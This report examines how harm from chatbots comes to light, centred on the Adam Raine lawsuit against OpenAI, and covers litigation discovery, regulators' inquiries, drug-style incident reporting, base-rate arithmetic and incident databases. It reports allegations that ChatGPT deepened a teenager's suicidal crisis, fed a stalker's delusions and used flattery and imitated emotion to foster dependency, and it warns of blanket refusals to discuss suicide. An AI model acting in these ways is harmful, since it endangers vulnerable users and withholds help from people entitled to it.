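The lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. By March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The software never stopped a conversation, and it gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations.

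The lawyers present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded, but they may have produced the scores themselves by running Adam's messages through the moderation tool OpenAI offers to developers. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, not necessarily what its live systems did detect.

The lawyers also drew on OpenAI's publications. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in tests that asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. Two days after the family sued, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some safeguards might not work in longer conversations.

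OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). It denied that ChatGPT caused his death and cited risk factors that, by his own account, he had for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited terms that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), added that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

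ChatGPT could have urged him to seek help a hundred times and still made his situation worse. California's new reports will count referrals to crisis services, so they might have made his case look like a safeguard working well.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and the Raines had opposed it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The cases do not appear to have a trial date.

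In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed one group of these, which includes a case about the death of a 15-year-old.

### What a court can compel

During the discovery stage of an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other, send it written questions and question its employees under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses to cooperate. The plaintiffs in a chatbot case can ask for records that don't appear in a transparency report, including the full chat log with timestamps, the safety score of each message, the tests the company ran before release and internal messages about the results.

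Lawsuits against social media companies can reveal their internal research. Court filings that became public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project without publishing it and later said the method was flawed.

Courts can also order companies to disclose more conversations than any outside researcher has obtained. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 (Anderson Kill's *OpenAI’s Discovery Dispute* (2025)). OpenAI had objected that the order gave too little weight to privacy. The objection has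 some merit, because the users were not parties to the case and most will never know that a publisher's lawyers may read their messages. The publishers want the logs as evidence about copyright, so they are unlikely to look for signs of dependency.

Discovery in the dependency cases has so far made very little public. Most of what is known about Adam Raine comes from his own devices and from documents OpenAI had already published. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be combined expected to go through terabytes of company data, but the February pause barred motions to force disclosure. Companies can also ask the court to keep documents sealed, and a settlement can end a case before a jury sees any of them, as happened in Garcia's.

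### Regulators' inquiries

Some regulators can demand the same kind of records without waiting for a victim to sue. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children before and after release, and how they enforce age limits.

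An auditor checking for user dependency would ask similar questions. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings, and its earlier 6(b) study of social media and video services took almost four years from orders to report. Australia's eSafety regulator published the answers of four companion app companies within months, and some of the companies changed their products.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which CBS News reported on 30 September in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive conduct and could lead to penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that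 the agency has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation seems to cover AI safety much more broadly than the 2025 orders did, so it may produce little about dependency.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The states also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. A state can prove that a safety claim was misleading by comparing what a company told parents with what its internal tests showed, without having to prove what caused any one death.

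### Reports of suspected harm, as with medicines

Lawsuits and investigations usually begin after serious harm has occurred. Drug regulators can learn of problems earlier through reporting schemes such as the UK's Yellow Card, which was set up in 1964 after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects. Many countries have similar systems.

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm sends a short report and doesn't need proof. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. A central body sorts the reports by drug and symptom, looks for unusual clusters and investigates them, usually with a proper study. It can add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

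A similar system for chatbots could take reports from doctors, school counsellors and relatives. Jonas's sister, who had no way to file a useful Article 16 notice, could report that her brother talks to a chatbot for hours every night and has stopped answering her calls. A useful form would ask which app the person used, when the problem began, roughly how long they used the app each day and whether they would let an investigator see the chats. The provider could then match the dates to model versions, since users rarely know which version they used.

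One report about Jonas would prove nothing, but forty similar reports in the month after an update would be a good reason to ask the provider for its usage data.

### What 200 reports would mean

Suppose the central body receives 200 reports in a year of people who developed psychosis for the first time while using ChatGPT. That sounds alarming, but some of ChatGPT's users would have become psychotic anyway. Studies put the yearly rate of new cases at very roughly 25 per 100,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users, so the number expected without any effect from the chatbot is:

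900,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 225,000 cases a year

The 200 reports are less than 0.1% of that. They could all be coincidences, but they can't show that ChatGPT is safe either. If ChatGPT caused 20,000 extra cases and doctors reported one in a hundred of them, the body would also receive 200 reports.

Now suppose the 200 reports concern a companion app with 100,000 users. That is eight times the expected 25, even if doctors reported every case. The excess might arise because the app attracts people already at high risk, but a regulator should investigate at once.

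Drug regulators often lack good user numbers too, so they compare reports about one drug with reports about others. If 10% of reports about one chatbot mentioned psychosis, but only 2.5% of reports about other chatbots did, the ratio would be four. Drug regulators commonly look more closely at a ratio above two, provided there are enough cases. A famous lawsuit may distort the ratio, because doctors may start to report psychosis mainly when the patient used the chatbot in the news.

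### Incident databases and reporting duties

The closest equivalent for AI is a set of public databases. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event. The reports there on Adam Raine's death include OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news articles.

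Incident databases are useful for finding examples and seeing how a safeguard failed. They are poor at detecting new problems, because most entries come from events that journalists have already covered. A rise in entries may only mean that newspapers are writing more about chatbots. The people who run the databases also can't follow up with a patient's doctor or demand the provider's logs.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, which the act defines to include death and serious harm to a person's health. The voluntary code that OpenAI signed gives providers 10 days to make a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. The reporting duty could cover a case like Adam's, but only once the provider knows of it and suspects that its model played a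 part. Doctors and relatives have no such duty, and the public does not see the reports.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, also requires incident reports, but for catastrophes and failures such as loss of control over a model, not for one user's dependency on a chatbot. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people who have been harmed sue the operator without waiting for a regulator.

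### Which cases come to light

A case normally needs severe harm, somebody who notices it and a record of the conversations. Adam's case had all three, but if he had deleted his chats, his parents might never have connected his death with ChatGPT. The families also needed lawyers willing to take their cases, who are much easier to find when someone has died than when someone has been lonely for a year.

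Jonas has a witness but no obvious injury, and only he can open his chat history. A reporting system might pick up his case, but a court almost certainly would not. Marta has no witness and no injury that she knows of. If a chatbot shifted the votes of 3,000 people like her, each might be content with its answers, and no one would have anything to report. Lawsuits, complaints and incident reports will therefore miss influence that is mild or welcome, however many people it affects.

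It can also miss harm to people outside the conversation until those people discover it. In a California lawsuit, Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but she alleges that he kept his access and that the company warned none of the people named in his chats.

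### Whether vivid cases mislead

Critics of this route argue that a dead teenager's chat log is a poor basis for policy. Readers see the chatbot's worst replies and assume those replies caused the death, though the teenager may have been ill for years. They also overestimate how common such cases are. A company under this pressure might make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which would cut off many people it was helping.

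The criticism is right about frequency, because we could not estimate from thirteen lawsuits, or even 1,300, what share of 900 million users come to harm. It is only partly right about cause. A log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, but a civil court does not need certainty, and it can hold a company liable for one cause among several. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT made his death more likely. They may even count against OpenAI if its software could detect that he was at high risk.

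A single case can also expose a fault that averages hide. A photograph like Adam's last one should not score 0%, however common or rare his situation was. OpenAI could collect similar images, measure how often its software misses them and fix it. Remedies need testing too. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents who link their accounts can receive safety notifications about their teenagers. Brinsa describes a later test with four linked parent accounts, in which two received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations.
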